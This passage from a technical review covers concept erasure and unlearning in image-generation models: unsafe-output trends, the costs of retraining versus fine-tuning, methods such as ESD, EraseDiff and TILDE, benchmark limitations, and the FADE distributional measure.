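Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026 with the same mostly adversarial prompts they used on their own models. The share of output that LlavaGuard labelled unsafe rose with release date by about 6 percentage points a year. The rank correlation between release date and unsafe output was 0.58, where 1 would mean every newer model was less safe than every older one. With only 17 models, a rough 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its strength.

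Worse filtering may explain part of the rise, but something besides the amount of unsafe training data has probably contributed. The rise was six points a year, or about 20 points over that period. In the controlled runs, increasing the unsafe share of the training data from zero to 9.6% added only 9.8 points, and the effect was levelling off. Other kinds of model might respond more strongly to unsafe data.

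Newer models are also better at following instructions and drawing realistic pictures. If an old model turns a prompt for a violent scene into an unrecognisable blur, a classifier may mark the result as safe. A newer model could draw the scene clearly and score worse, even if its developers filtered the data just as carefully. Friedrich and colleagues consider this explanation plausible, partly because fine-tuning their own models on safe, attractive images also increased unsafe output. Comparing models that follow harmless prompts equally well would help separate the effect of filtering from that of ability.

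Developers also disagree about what they are trying to prevent. Friedrich and colleagues point out that a company may target only illegal content, such as child abuse material and sexual images of real people made without their consent. Its model could meet that aim and still do badly on a test that includes weapons, hate and self-harm. Nudity stayed about level over the years while hate and self-harm rose most steeply, as one would expect if developers filter for sexual content and pay less attention to the rest.

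The data filters described for Ovis-Image include safety requirements, while those described for LLaDA2.0-Uni test only quality. Friedrich and colleagues ask developers to be more open about their safety measures. Unless developers report how much of each training set was unsafe and describe any later safety training, outsiders cannot tell which repair a released model has had or whether it worked.

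An earlier study seems to contradict the trend. Schneider and Hagendorff (2024), in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, tested ten Stable Diffusion models and found that the newest, Stable Diffusion 3, was the safest. A commercial moderation service classified 55.13% of Stable Diffusion 3's images as safe, compared with an average of 35.5% across all ten models and 18.38% for the worst. The researchers saw no sign that any model refused harmful requests.

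The two results are compatible because the prompts were different. Of the 40 prompts that did not involve public figures, Schneider and Hagendorff devoted 30 to nudity or sexual acts and only 10 to violence. Their test therefore concentrated on the category in which the survey found no increase over time. Five of their ten models were the most downloaded on Civitai, and these were generally less safe than the five from Hugging Face. A good result from one new model is also consistent with a rising average across 17 models.

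A model can get a better safety score simply because it has not learned to draw something well, so a "safe" image in this study was not always evidence of a safety measure. The models cropped 54% of the pictures of nude men at the waist, hiding the genitals, and sometimes drew men with female anatomy. Schneider and Hagendorff attribute such errors mainly to the training data, which probably contained more female nudity. Stable Diffusion 3 differs from the older models in many ways, and the study was not designed to determine which of them made it safer.

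### What each repair costs

Papers sometimes attribute Stable Diffusion's training compute to the wrong version. Gandikota and colleagues give 150,000 GPU-hours for version 2.0 but cite the model card for version 1.4. CompVis' version 1 card lists 150,000, while Stability AI's version 2 card lists 200,000. The heading above the 200,000 figure still reads "Stable Diffusion v1", probably because the developers reused the older card as a template. Each card describes several models, and neither specifies which of them the total covers.

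Both versions were trained on 256 A100 GPUs. If the work was spread evenly across them, version 1's 150,000 GPU-hours took about 24 days and version 2's 200,000 took about 33. At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, version 1 would have cost $600,000 to train and version 2 $800,000. A university laboratory with eight A100s would need almost three years to train version 2.

These totals overstate the cost of removing explicit images, because Stability AI also wanted a new text encoder and better pictures. A company already about to train a new version pays only for the filtering. The full cost of a training run applies when a developer discovers a problem or receives a removal request after the model is finished.

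Friedrich and colleagues trained models from scratch in 21 initial runs that together took about 2,581 GPU-hours on H100 processors, less than 2% of the hours used for Stable Diffusion 1. These runs averaged 123 GPU-hours each, or roughly 15 hours on a machine with eight H100s, which would cost about $500 at $4 per GPU-hour. Later runs took around 20 hours each on four newer processors.

Most of the saving came from training on fewer images. Stable Diffusion 2 trained for 1.4 million steps with 2,048 images per step, which comes to about 2.9 billion images, counting repeats. Friedrich and colleagues' models processed 25.6 million, less than a hundredth as many, based on the batch size given in their paper. Newer processors and more efficient training methods presumably explain most of the remaining difference.

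The cheaper models were not equivalent replacements. Friedrich and colleagues measured an FID, where lower is better, of about 28 on captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Gandikota and colleagues measured 14.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, although the two teams may have used different settings. Most of the cheap runs also used pictures generated by FLUX and Midjourney, so they benefited from the much more expensive training of those systems. The run on 1.5 million web photographs shows that training can be cheap without synthetic data, but not that the resulting model would satisfy users of a commercial product.

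Labelling the data also takes computation. At LlavaGuard's speed in the controlled runs, labelling the 5.85 billion entries of LAION-5B would take roughly 270,000 GPU-hours, more than Stability AI reported for training version 2. Stability AI avoided this by using LAION's ready-made classifier, but there may be no such classifier for other content a developer wants to remove, such as one painter's style. The developer would then have to build one and run it on the whole dataset.

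Fine-tuning needs much less data and compute than retraining. Gandikota and colleagues ran ESD for 1,000 steps with one image per step, using only the trained model and the name of the concept. Each step takes more compute than an ordinary training step because the method has to generate a partly finished image and run the original model on it twice, but the total is still very small. Friedrich and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning runs, which were much larger at 20,000 steps of 256 images, took about 34 GPU-hours each.

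The table compares the two repairs. The middle column uses the average from Friedrich and colleagues' first 21 runs, two of which used a larger model. The estimate for re-evaluation also comes from their experiments and covers generating 10,000 images and checking them with four classifiers.

| | Retraining Stable Diffusion 2 | Retraining a 1.2-billion-parameter research model | Fine-tuning with ESD |
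|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 200,000 A100-hours | About 123 H100-hours | 1,000 steps of one image each |
| Access to training data | Filtered images and captions from LAION-5B | 7.85 million filtered images and captions | None |
| Labelling | Ready-made classifier; roughly 270,000 GPU-hours with LlavaGuard instead | About 370 GPU-hours | None |
| Re-evaluation | About 2 GPU-hours per 10,000 images | About 2 GPU-hours per 10,000 images | About 2 GPU-hours per 10,000 images |
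| A further removal request | Another full run, plus any new labelling | About 123 GPU-hours, plus up to 370 for new labels | Another 1,000 steps |

The effort of re-evaluating a model depends more on how many things a developer has to test than on computation. Retraining changes every weight in the denoiser, so the developer has to repeat all the quality and safety tests. After fine-tuning, the most urgent tests are those of the erased concept and closely related ones, but damage can appear elsewhere too. A compute estimate for either method doesn't include the work of writing prompts, inspecting doubtful images and deciding whether the model is fit for release.

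Retraining from scratch is no longer impractical for every model, though Gandikota and colleagues call it "prohibitive" for large ones. A research group that already has a few million images and labels can retrain a model with about a billion parameters in less than a day. At the scale of Stable Diffusion 2, a company with hundreds of processors can retrain for a planned release, but hardly for each complaint. Handling ten requests in one run would take 20,000 GPU-hours per request, and the people who made the first requests would have to wait.

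Cheaper training does not help someone who has a model but not its training data. That person can filter a different dataset and train a new model, but the new model will differ from the old one in many other ways.

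## How fine-tuning methods work and how they tested

Fine-tuning methods differ in what they teach the model to do with the unwanted concept and in how they protect everything else. The first methods, from 2023, focused on removing the concept, while later ones built the protection into the training objective. No method has fully achieved both removal and protection. George and colleagues compared eleven methods, including their own. Every method that erased more than 90% of the targets in a category scored 76% or less on prompts for related concepts, while the original model's overall accuracy was 89%.

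### Early methods: reversing or redirecting the prompt

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) uses the original model as a teacher. Guidance normally pushes the noise estimate towards the prompt, and Gandikota and colleagues train a copy of the model to move the other way. For a noisy image z and the concept's name c, the copy should output

target = ε(z) − η · (ε(z, c) − ε(z))

where ε is the frozen original denoiser and η is the strength of the erasure. In the earlier example of guidance, the estimate for one pixel was 0.5 with the caption and 0.3 without it. At η = 1, the target is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. A user who then generates an image with a guidance strength of 2 gets 3 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.3 for that pixel, whereas the original model gave 0.9.

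At each training step, the copy generates a partly finished image from the concept's name alone. The software runs the original model on that image with and without the name to calculate the target, then adjusts the copy's weights to bring its estimate closer to that target.

This target also makes images related to the concept less likely. It corresponds to dividing each image's probability without a prompt by the likelihood of the name given that image, with that likelihood raised to the power η. Suppose that landscapes and photographs of cars are equally common without a prompt, but "Van Gogh" is 100 times more likely as a caption for a landscape than for a car photograph. At η = 1, the target for his name makes cars 100 times as common as landscapes. An energy tilt would penalise a landscape only if it showed Van Gogh's style. A real sampler would not reproduce this ratio exactly, but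 the effect may explain why ESD can damage concepts close to the one it erases.

ESD's loss has no term that protects other concepts. Gandikota and colleagues limit the damage to them by training briefly and choosing which layers to train. ESD-x, which they recommend for artists' styles, changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, so it suppresses a concept mainly when the prompt names it. ESD-u changes the remaining layers and suppresses the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so it is better suited to removing nudity.

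In a test of style removal, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image was by the same artist as five genuine works. Other genuine works by the artist averaged 3.85, and Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21. The imitations averaged 1.12 after ESD-x and 2.00 with Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers generation away from a concept without changing the model's weights.

Whole objects were harder to erase. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to make ten models, each with one kind of object erased, and checked the images with a classifier. On average, it recognised the erased object in 12.6% of images, down from 78.2%, but accuracy on the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing "French horn" worked almost perfectly but cut accuracy on the other objects from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing "church" removed features such as crosses but often left the building,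 and the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of images.

Nupur Kumari and colleagues introduced Concept Ablation in the same year. It redirects the unwanted concept to an anchor concept, for example by training the model so that its noise estimate for "a painting by Van Gogh" matches the original model's estimate for "a painting". The developer has to supply the anchor but doesn't need the original dataset. Matching the anchor also helps preserve image quality, because the model learns to produce an ordinary picture instead of only learning to avoid the unwanted concept.

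In George and colleagues' tests, Concept Ablation removed Van Gogh's style from 95% of images and the actor Brad Pitt from 99%. It mostly failed on common animals, removing cats from only 33% of images and dogs from 23%. The choice of anchor also introduces a bias, because all the probability taken from the erased concept goes to the anchor. George and colleagues cite evidence that the resulting errors accumulate when a developer erases several concepts in turn.

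ESD and Concept Ablation are now used mainly as baselines. Later methods replaced their indirect protection with explicit constraints on retained data, the model's weights or its output distribution.

### Forgetting and retention as one constrained problem

The obvious way to protect retained images is to include them in training. A developer can add the ordinary denoising loss on the retain set to a second loss that rewards forgetting, but the two often pull the weights in opposite directions. Wu, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models*, propose a method called EraseDiff that treats forgetting as a constraint:

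minimise the retention loss

subject to: forgetting loss − lowest forgetting loss reachable from the current weights ≤ 0

The retention loss is the ordinary denoising loss on the retain set. The forgetting loss is computed on unwanted images with their labels, such as "airplane", and trains the denoiser to give the estimate it would give for a different label. The method therefore needs examples from both the forget set and the retain set.

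Each round begins with a temporary copy of the model. The software trains the copy for a few steps on the forgetting loss alone to estimate how much lower that loss could go. Call the remaining gap g. It then updates the real model in the direction

retention gradient + λ · gradient of g

and chooses λ so that the gap is sure to shrink, at least for a small enough step. If the retention gradient already shrinks the gap fast enough, λ is zero.

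Suppose a model has two weights, with a retention gradient of (1, 0) and a gradient of g of (−0.5, 1). Following the retention gradient alone would widen the gap, because the dot product of the two gradients is −0.5. If the method requires a dot product of at least 0.125 between the update direction and the gradient of g, the formula gives λ = (0.125 + 0.5)/1.25 = 0.5 and an update direction of (0.75, 0.5). A small step against this direction reduces both the retention loss and the gap.

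The algorithm cannot always reduce both losses. When the two gradients are nearly opposite, the constraint still guarantees progress on forgetting, so the retention loss can rise. Wu and colleagues prove that the points where the algorithm settles are Pareto optimal, meaning that neither loss can improve without worsening the other. This does not guarantee that the model will meet a developer's target, because a model that forgets very little can also be Pareto optimal.

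Wu and colleagues examined the conflict by removing airplanes from a small model trained on CIFAR-10. When they simply summed the two losses, the updates alternated between helping one goal and harming the other, while EraseDiff's updates mostly helped both. They report that EraseDiff ran twice as fast as one earlier method and 11 times as fast as another on a small model.

EraseDiff did less well in George and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion. It preserved related concepts better than most other methods but removed only 39% of objects, 52% of characters and 32% of styles. Its updates may have reduced both losses throughout without coming close to erasing the concept.

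### Working with only part of the data

Many people who want to repair a model have examples of what they want removed but no clean dataset to set against them. Panda, M S and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints*, designed Variational Diffusion Unlearning for this case. It starts from Bayes' rule applied to the weights θ of the network:

P(θ | retain set) ∝ P(θ | all data) / P(forget set | θ)

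The left side is the distribution of weights that retraining would give. The right side says that a developer can get there from the existing model by favouring weights that make the unwanted images less likely. Panda and colleagues approximate each weight's distribution under the full data with a separate bell curve, which has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. This leads to the loss

−(1 − γ) · (weighted denoising loss on unwanted images) + γ · Σ (θᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²)

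The first term makes the model worse at denoising the unwanted images. The second keeps the weights near their old values, and γ sets the balance between the two terms. Training takes ordinary gradient steps on this loss, using only the unwanted images.

The penalty is strongest for weights that the original data determined precisely. Moving a weight by 0.02 adds 2 to the penalty if its σ is 0.01, but only 0.02 if its σ is 0.1. The penalty protects the rest of the model indirectly, since a small change to the weights can still alter some outputs greatly. The formula also assumes that the weights vary independently, which is unlikely in a neural network.

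Panda and colleagues removed whole classes from small models trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and tinyImageNet, and removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion. Besides a few unwanted images, the method needs the value of each σᵢ. *ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the method out of its comparison because it relies on several models trained independently on the same dataset, which someone who has downloaded a single released model does not have.

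Another approach assumes plenty of data but few labels. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation*, start with a large unlabelled dataset that contains some unwanted images, plus a small set of images known to be unwanted. Rearranging the earlier mixture of W and U, with unwanted share s, gives the average loss on wanted images without anyone having to identify them:

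(1 − s) · (average loss on W) = (average loss on all data) − s · (average loss on U)

Suppose 10% of the images are unwanted, and the average loss is 0.12 on the full dataset and 0.30 on the labelled unwanted images. The average loss on the wanted images is then (0.12 − 0.1 × 0.30)/0.9 = 0.10. Training can minimise this loss as if the dataset contained only wanted images.

Takahashi and colleagues also want the model to do badly on the unwanted images. Maximising the loss on those images would send it to infinity and ruin the model, so they use a penalty that fades as the loss grows. For a denoising loss of ℓ on an unwanted image, the penalty is −ln(1 − exp(−ℓ)). This is 2.35 when ℓ is 0.1, 0.46 when ℓ is 1 and 0.05 when ℓ is 3, so raising an already high loss barely reduces the penalty.

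At each step, the algorithm draws a batch from each dataset, calculates the two terms and updates the weights. Because the batches are small, the subtraction sometimes gives a negative estimate of the average loss on the wanted images, although the true average cannot be negative. The algorithm then reverses the update until the estimate is no longer negative. Continued training on the unlabelled dataset preserves the rest of the model's behaviour.

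The same procedure can start from random weights or from a trained model, so it can be used for either retraining from scratch or fine-tuning. In an example on MNIST, the goal was to generate even digits and avoid odd ones, and a tenth of the unlabelled training images were odd. A model trained the ordinary way produced some odd digits, while one trained with subtraction produced even digits. Takahashi and colleagues report that the method also prevented unwanted output on other datasets without lowering image quality.

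The result depends on s and on the labelled sample. If the developer estimates s too low, some unwanted images still count as wanted, and if the estimate is too high, the subtraction removes too much. The sample must also represent the whole unwanted region, since subtracting labelled photographs of nudity would not remove drawings of it. A filter must cover the whole region too, but it has to find each unwanted file, whereas this method needs only a representative sample and a good estimate of s.

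### Training towards the energy tilt

*TILDE* (George and colleagues, July 2026) trains the model towards the energy tilt derived in the theory section. This requires a way to score images and a way to move the denoiser towards the tilted distribution.

The score comes from CLIP. For Pikachu, the software compares each image with a few short descriptions, such as "a photo of Pikachu", and averages the similarities. The energy is zero up to a threshold τ and rises steeply above it:

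E(x) = k · (exp(10 · (similarity − τ)) − 1)

George and colleagues set τ to 0.22 for characters, 0.21 for objects and 0.20 for styles. They suggest choosing τ so that 90 to 95% of harmless images fall below it. They tried values of k from 0.5 to 5 and recommend the smallest one that reliably removes the concept. At τ = 0.22, an image with a similarity of 0.30 keeps 29% of its original weight if k is 1, but 0.2% if k is 5.

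The training method comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to produce each outcome with probability proportional to a given score. This should preserve variety, whereas a method that only maximises the score can end up producing just a few safe pictures.

For each batch, the software takes four prompts that name the concept and generates an image from each in 50 steps. It revisits five of those steps and compares the fine-tuned denoiser's move with the original's. The difference, divided by the variance of the step, should equal

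−aₜ² · (gradient of E at the estimated clean image) + g

where aₜ is the weight of the clean image in the noisy one, and g is the output of a small extra network that corrects for errors in this estimate. The energy's gradient points towards stronger evidence of Pikachu, so the minus sign moves the image away from it. If the estimated picture scores below the threshold, the gradient is zero and the original move is nearly right already. Another loss applies a matching condition to the noisier image at each step.

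Training changes only the extra network and low-rank adapters in the attention layers. Erasing one concept takes 1,000 batches, or three to five hours on an A100 processor. The method needs prompts and CLIP but no training images, anchor concept or retain set. The threshold, the comparison with the original model and the small adapters together limit changes to the model's other outputs.

George and colleagues tested these parts by removing or replacing them one at a time while erasing Pikachu. "Forgetting" is the share of images without Pikachu among those generated from Pikachu prompts. The other columns show accuracy on related prompts, such as those for other Pokémon characters, and on general prompts.

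| Version | Forgetting | Related | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| No threshold | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Maximising a forgetting reward | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Matching probabilities instead of their gradients | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| No extra network g | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| No residual form | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Full method plus general prompts to retain | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
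| Full method plus related prompts to retain | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The threshold made the largest difference to related concepts. Without it, every image carries some penalty, and accuracy on related prompts fell to 0.08. Reward maximisation removed Pikachu almost as well as the full method but cut general accuracy to 0.33. George and colleagues take this as confirmation that proportional sampling prevents the model from collapsing onto a few images that lack the concept. The drop in accuracy shows a clear loss of general ability, but it doesn't measure whether the images became less varied.

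The evidence for the residual form, in which the model learns only a correction to the original, is weaker. Dropping it reduced forgetting by three points and slightly improved accuracy on related concepts. The ablations also cover only one character, Pikachu, which has a distinctive look and an unusual name. Adding related prompts raised accuracy on related concepts from 0.76 to 0.84, so the target distribution alone had not fully protected them.

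### The trade-off between forgetting and side effects

George and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each concept, they wrote 20 prompts not used in training and generated eight images from each. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, then answered yes-or-no questions about whether a given concept was in the image. Each table cell gives the percentages for forgetting, related prompts and general prompts, in that order.

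| Method | Objects | Characters | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 74 / 58 / 79 | 97 / 36 / 77 | 55 / 81 / 84 |
| ESD-x | 77 / 58 / 78 | 98 / 23 / 55 | 70 / 71 / 82 |
| Concept Ablation | 61 / 91 / 90 | 97 / 59 / 87 | 86 / 72 / 87 |
| UCE | 62 / 87 / 83 | 92 / 57 / 67 | 29 / 93 / 87 |
| MACE | 44 / 79 / 83 | 99 / 17 / 22 | 100 / 3 / 1 |
| DUO | 91 / 76 / 88 | 97 / 46 / 86 | 56 / 49 / 87 |
| EraseDiff | 39 / 83 / 88 | 52 / 78 / 88 | 32 / 85 / 88 |
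| EraseFlow | 82 / 53 / 72 | 99 / 16 / 57 | 86 / 52 / 72 |
| TILDE | 97 / 72 / 86 | 99 / 64 / 87 | 88 / 76 / 84 |

UCE and MACE edit how the model represents the unwanted concept, DUO trains on preferences between images, and EraseFlow uses a different GFlowNet loss. The table omits two methods that did no better than TILDE on any of these measures.

Methods that removed less of the target content tended to preserve more of everything else. EraseDiff kept 78% accuracy on characters related to the targets but left the target character in almost half the images. ESD-u removed nearly all the target characters, but its accuracy on related characters fell to 36%. MACE scored 100% for forgetting styles because it broke the model, which then got only 1% of general prompts right.

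A poor method can do more damage than the erasure requires, so the trade-off does not explain every bad result. DUO, for example, removed more objects than ESD-u and also did better on related and general prompts. The choice is therefore among the methods that no other method beats on every measure, such as DUO and TILDE for objects. TILDE scored six points higher on removal, while DUO scored four points higher on related prompts and two on general ones.

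Testing only general prompts misses much of the damage to related concepts. After DUO erased characters, the model was 86% accurate on general prompts, close to the original model's 89%, but only 46% accurate on related characters.

When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase golf balls, accuracy on nine other objects, such as churches and French horns, fell from 76.1% to 65.6%. George and colleagues instead tested ESD-u on concepts closely connected with golf balls and measured 26% accuracy. Those prompts were evidently hard, since no method exceeded 67% on them, but ESD-u still did far worse than the best method.

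TILDE has the best overall balance in the table, though its lead over the older Concept Ablation depends on the target. TILDE removed cats from 96% of images and dogs from 94%, while Concept Ablation mostly failed to remove either. Both methods removed Van Gogh's style from 95% of images, but Concept Ablation scored higher on related prompts (81% against 75%). Concept Ablation also removed cartoon style from 97% of images, compared with 82% for TILDE. TILDE's higher average for styles therefore comes from the remaining style, Monet. The two methods were almost equal at removing Brad Pitt, but Concept Ablation had 70% accuracy on related people, compared with 55% for TILDE.

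ESD-x's averages for characters include a Pikachu result that looks like a failed run or missing data. It has zeros in every column except forgetting, including image-text similarity, where even badly broken models score well above zero. Without it, those averages would be about 30% on related prompts and 73% on general ones. The caption lists four objects, but the object averages match five, including dogs. Leaving out dogs would raise Concept Ablation's forgetting score for objects from 61% to about 71%, and TILDE's accuracy on related objects from 72% to about 76%.

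George and colleagues ran all the methods in the comparison themselves, including the rivals. They knew their own method best and set its threshold separately for each category. Better settings might have prevented some of the rival methods' failures. MACE, for instance, removed Pikachu from 96% of images and kept 85% general accuracy, but that accuracy fell to 1 or 2% when it was used to remove the other three characters. Independent tests, with each method tuned by people who know it well, would be stronger evidence.

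George and colleagues used different models for training and judging. TILDE learns from CLIP, so a judge based on CLIP might have scored it well for exploiting CLIP's errors instead of removing the concept. Using Qwen2.5-VL as the judge reduces that risk. The researchers preferred it to standard classifiers because those cover few concepts and often mislabel generated images, and they report that its answers agreed better with manual inspection.

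The secondary scores measure how well an image fits its prompt. They are less independent because they use the same CLIP model that TILDE trains against. On prompts for bananas, TILDE scored 22.6 and DUO scored 29.4, although both removed almost every banana. TILDE may have lost more of the surrounding scene, or training against CLIP may have lowered its score directly. Asking the judge separately about the rest of the scene would help distinguish these explanations.

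### Forgetting particular images

Removing a memorised image is a different task, because the model should still be able to draw the same subject. Raising the loss on that image quickly damages the rest of the model. ReTrack instead adds noise to the image and trains the denoiser to return to the most similar images in the retain set. Shi and colleagues prove that the full version of this loss, before it is shortened to a few neighbours, is equivalent to ordinary training on the retain set, but concentrates on the part of the model that needs to change. In *BEND*, Leghettas and Püschel (2026) applied ReTrack to 48 images that Stable Diffusion had memorised. At most noise levels, it trained the model towards a single retained image, which for ten of the 48 was similar enough to the original to suggest significant copying. Their own method, also called BEND, trains towards the average of the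 retained images for the same prompt. An average is blurry, so BEND also searches for a loss that gives suitable weights to coarse shapes and fine detail. One BEND model removed all 48 images, with an average similarity to the originals of 0.084, compared with 0.094 to 0.120 for versions of ReTrack. On an automatic measure of image quality, it scored 0.81, and the ReTrack versions scored 0.64 to 0.69. BEND's search had rewarded low similarity and good-looking images, so a test with other measures would be useful.

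### What benchmark scores can and cannot establish

Benchmarks are good at exposing failures. If a model still draws cats in two-thirds of the images after fine-tuning meant to erase them, no further test is needed to show that the erasure failed. The related and general scores also show when a method removes its target by damaging the model, as MACE did with styles. When researchers test every method with the same prompts and the same judge, large differences in the scores are good evidence of how the methods compare at those settings.

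A high forgetting score is harder to interpret because it is based on 160 images, eight for each of 20 prompts. If none of them shows the concept, the true rate for such prompts could still be almost 2%, and the uncertainty is greater if images from the same prompt tend to give the same result. A service that generated a million images from such prompts could then produce nearly 20,000 that show the erased concept.

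The prompts also matter more than the number of images. George and colleagues asked a language model for simple descriptions of four to ten words that feature the concept prominently. These prompts test whether a direct request still works, but not whether someone could still get Pikachu by describing it without naming it or by searching for an unusual prompt. A result for Pikachu also doesn't carry over to nudity, which has no single name or appearance. George and colleagues list nudity among their categories but report no results for it in their main comparison.

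Yes-or-no questions don't detect other kinds of damage. A model that drew the same Squirtle every time would pass every test on prompts for Squirtle, even if the original had drawn hundreds of different ones. FID can detect some of this damage because it compares whole sets of images. George and colleagues calculate it against the original model's output, so a low value shows that harmless images have changed little, but not that the model resembles one that never trained on the concept.

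## Comparisons with retrained models: does fine-tuning reach the same result?

Cho and colleagues compared fine-tuned image generators with models trained without the unwanted style. All four fine-tuning methods left the generator further from these comparison models than it was before fine-tuning, even though two of the methods removed the style from 98–100% of images. However, the comparison models probably started from Stable Diffusion instead of random weights, so their earlier training may have included the style. Developers also disagree about whether a safe model needs to match a retrained one.

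### What a classifier misses

A classifier checks only whether a picture shows the unwanted concept, and very different models can pass that check. Suppose that a prompt for Van Gogh's style can produce three kinds of picture:

| Model | Van Gogh's style | Blue wash | Plain photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Retain-only | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned | 1% | 1% | 98% |

Fine-tuning removed the Van Gogh style without bringing the model any closer to the retain-only model, which never learned it. A Van Gogh classifier gives the fine-tuned and retain-only models the same forgetting score, 99%, but the KL divergence between them, summed over both directions, is 8.9 nats, the same as before fine-tuning.

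A score can also improve even when the model has forgotten nothing. Cho and colleagues give an example from TOFU, a language-model benchmark about invented authors. Its forget-quality score depends on the probabilities a model assigns to reworded answers, and zero is the best value. Fine-tuning raised one model's score from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still gave the original answers word for word.

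### How FADE works

Cho and colleagues propose a measure called Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE). It is the sum of the two KL divergences between the models, for the same prompt:

FADE = D(retain-only‖fine-tuned) + D(fine-tuned‖retain-only)

The exact probability of an image is too expensive to compute, so they estimate each divergence from denoising losses. For the first one, the software generates images with the retain-only model, adds known noise ε at 100 noise levels, and asks both denoisers to estimate that noise. The estimate is

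D(retain-only‖fine-tuned) ≈ average of Σ γₜ · (‖ε − ε_fine-tuned‖² − ‖ε − ε_retain-only‖²)

where γₜ is a weight set by the noise schedule. The second divergence uses images from the fine-tuned model and swaps the two roles.

A denoiser's error consists of unavoidable uncertainty and its distance from the best answer (see the theory section). If each denoiser is the best possible one for its own model's images, the unavoidable part cancels, leaving the squared difference between the two noise estimates. FADE is therefore low when the two denoisers give almost the same noise estimates for each other's images.

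The estimate assumes that the gap between the true log-likelihood and the bound behind the training loss is similar for both models. This is reasonable for two models trained in the same way, but less certain for a method such as ESD, which trains the denoiser to match an altered noise estimate instead of the added noise.

A FADE of zero means the two distributions are identical. In practice, values never quite reach zero, because even two retain-only models differ when trained with different random seeds. Cho and colleagues measure that difference and use it as the practical target. No fixed FADE value marks the point at which a person would notice a difference, since small discrepancies add up over the whole image and all the noise levels. A high value is therefore good evidence that two models differ, but it doesn't reliably indicate how different their images look.

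### The UnlearnCanvas experiment

UnlearnCanvas is a benchmark of pictures that each show one object in one of 50 artistic styles. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the whole benchmark, then used four methods (ESD, EraseDiff, SalUn and Scissorhands) to remove Monet's, Picasso's or Van Gogh's style from the resulting model. SalUn and Scissorhands concentrate on the weights most influential for the unwanted data. They trained their retain-only models on the benchmark without any of the three styles.

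The accuracy columns in this table are averages over the three styles. "Forgetting" is the share of images that the benchmark's classifier did not assign to the unwanted style.

| Model | Forgetting | Accuracy on other styles | FADE, Monet | FADE, Picasso | FADE, Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% | 98% | 84.4 | 86.0 | 108.2 |
| EraseDiff | 99% | 71% | 334.7 | 341.5 | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100% | 76% | 180.9 | 176.3 | 209.4 |
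| SalUn | 63% | 91% | 214.6 | 213.3 | 216.9 |
| Scissorhands | 87% | 55% | 171.6 | 186.2 | 149.2 |
| Retain-only, different seed | 99% | 93% | 0.27 | 1.03 | 1.92 |

Every method increased FADE for every style. The smallest increase was for Scissorhands on Van Gogh, from 108 to 149, and the largest was for EraseDiff on Picasso, from 86 to 342. Two retain-only models, by contrast, were less than 2 nats apart.

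FADE responds to more than the unwanted style. After SalUn, the classifier still recognised Van Gogh's style in 74% of images, but FADE had doubled, so the method had evidently changed the images in other ways. A relatively low FADE is not a sign of a good model either. Scissorhands had the lowest average FADE of the four methods, but it got only 55% of the other styles right. Cho and colleagues focus on FADE for prompts about the unwanted concept, which can miss damage elsewhere, but they point out that developers can also compute it on retained prompts.

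The retain-only models' 93% accuracy on other styles may be due to the experiment's design rather than to retraining itself. These models were trained without any of the three target styles, whereas each fine-tuned model was fine-tuned to remove only one. If the test of "other styles" included the remaining two, the retain-only models would fail on two of 49 styles, which would lower an accuracy of 98% to about 94%.

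### A consistent wrong style

Cho and colleagues also found that when they asked retain-only models for one of the missing styles, the models produced a recognisable style that was not the one requested. Prompts for Monet gave a mixture of red and blue watercolours, prompts for Picasso gave wavy backgrounds in dark brown and blue, and prompts for Van Gogh gave cooler blue tones. Each substitute style was much the same across 20 kinds of object and three training seeds.

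ESD and EraseDiff scored at least 98% on forgetting but produced pictures with little style of any kind. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the training targets, which teach the model to ignore the artist's name. A retain-only model is not trained to ignore the name. Its text encoder turns the name into numbers, and the denoiser responds to them as it would to the name of some other style.

This difference could reveal the erasure. Someone who tries many artists' names and gets a plain picture only for Van Gogh can infer that the developer removed him. That hardly matters for a famous painter, but it could matter for a private person who asked a company to remove photographs of them.

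Language models showed a similar pattern. Cho and colleagues asked models that had never trained on one of TOFU's invented authors what her father did for a living, and the models made similar guesses. For the answer "a professional videographer", the negative log-probability was between 1.2 and 6.4 across three retain-only models, but at least 14.4 after every unlearning method. The fine-tuned models instead tended to repeat a word, produce gibberish or decline to answer. FADE needs no denoising approximation for language models, because they give exact probabilities, yet no method came close to the target. The approximation alone is therefore unlikely to explain the image result.

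### What the retain-only models had already seen

Cho and colleagues say which images they used to train their retain-only image models, but not which weights they started from. The weights were probably those of Stable Diffusion 1.5, since George and colleagues, who also used UnlearnCanvas to calculate FADE, describe the benchmark's procedure as fine-tuning a fresh copy of that model on the dataset without the unwanted style.

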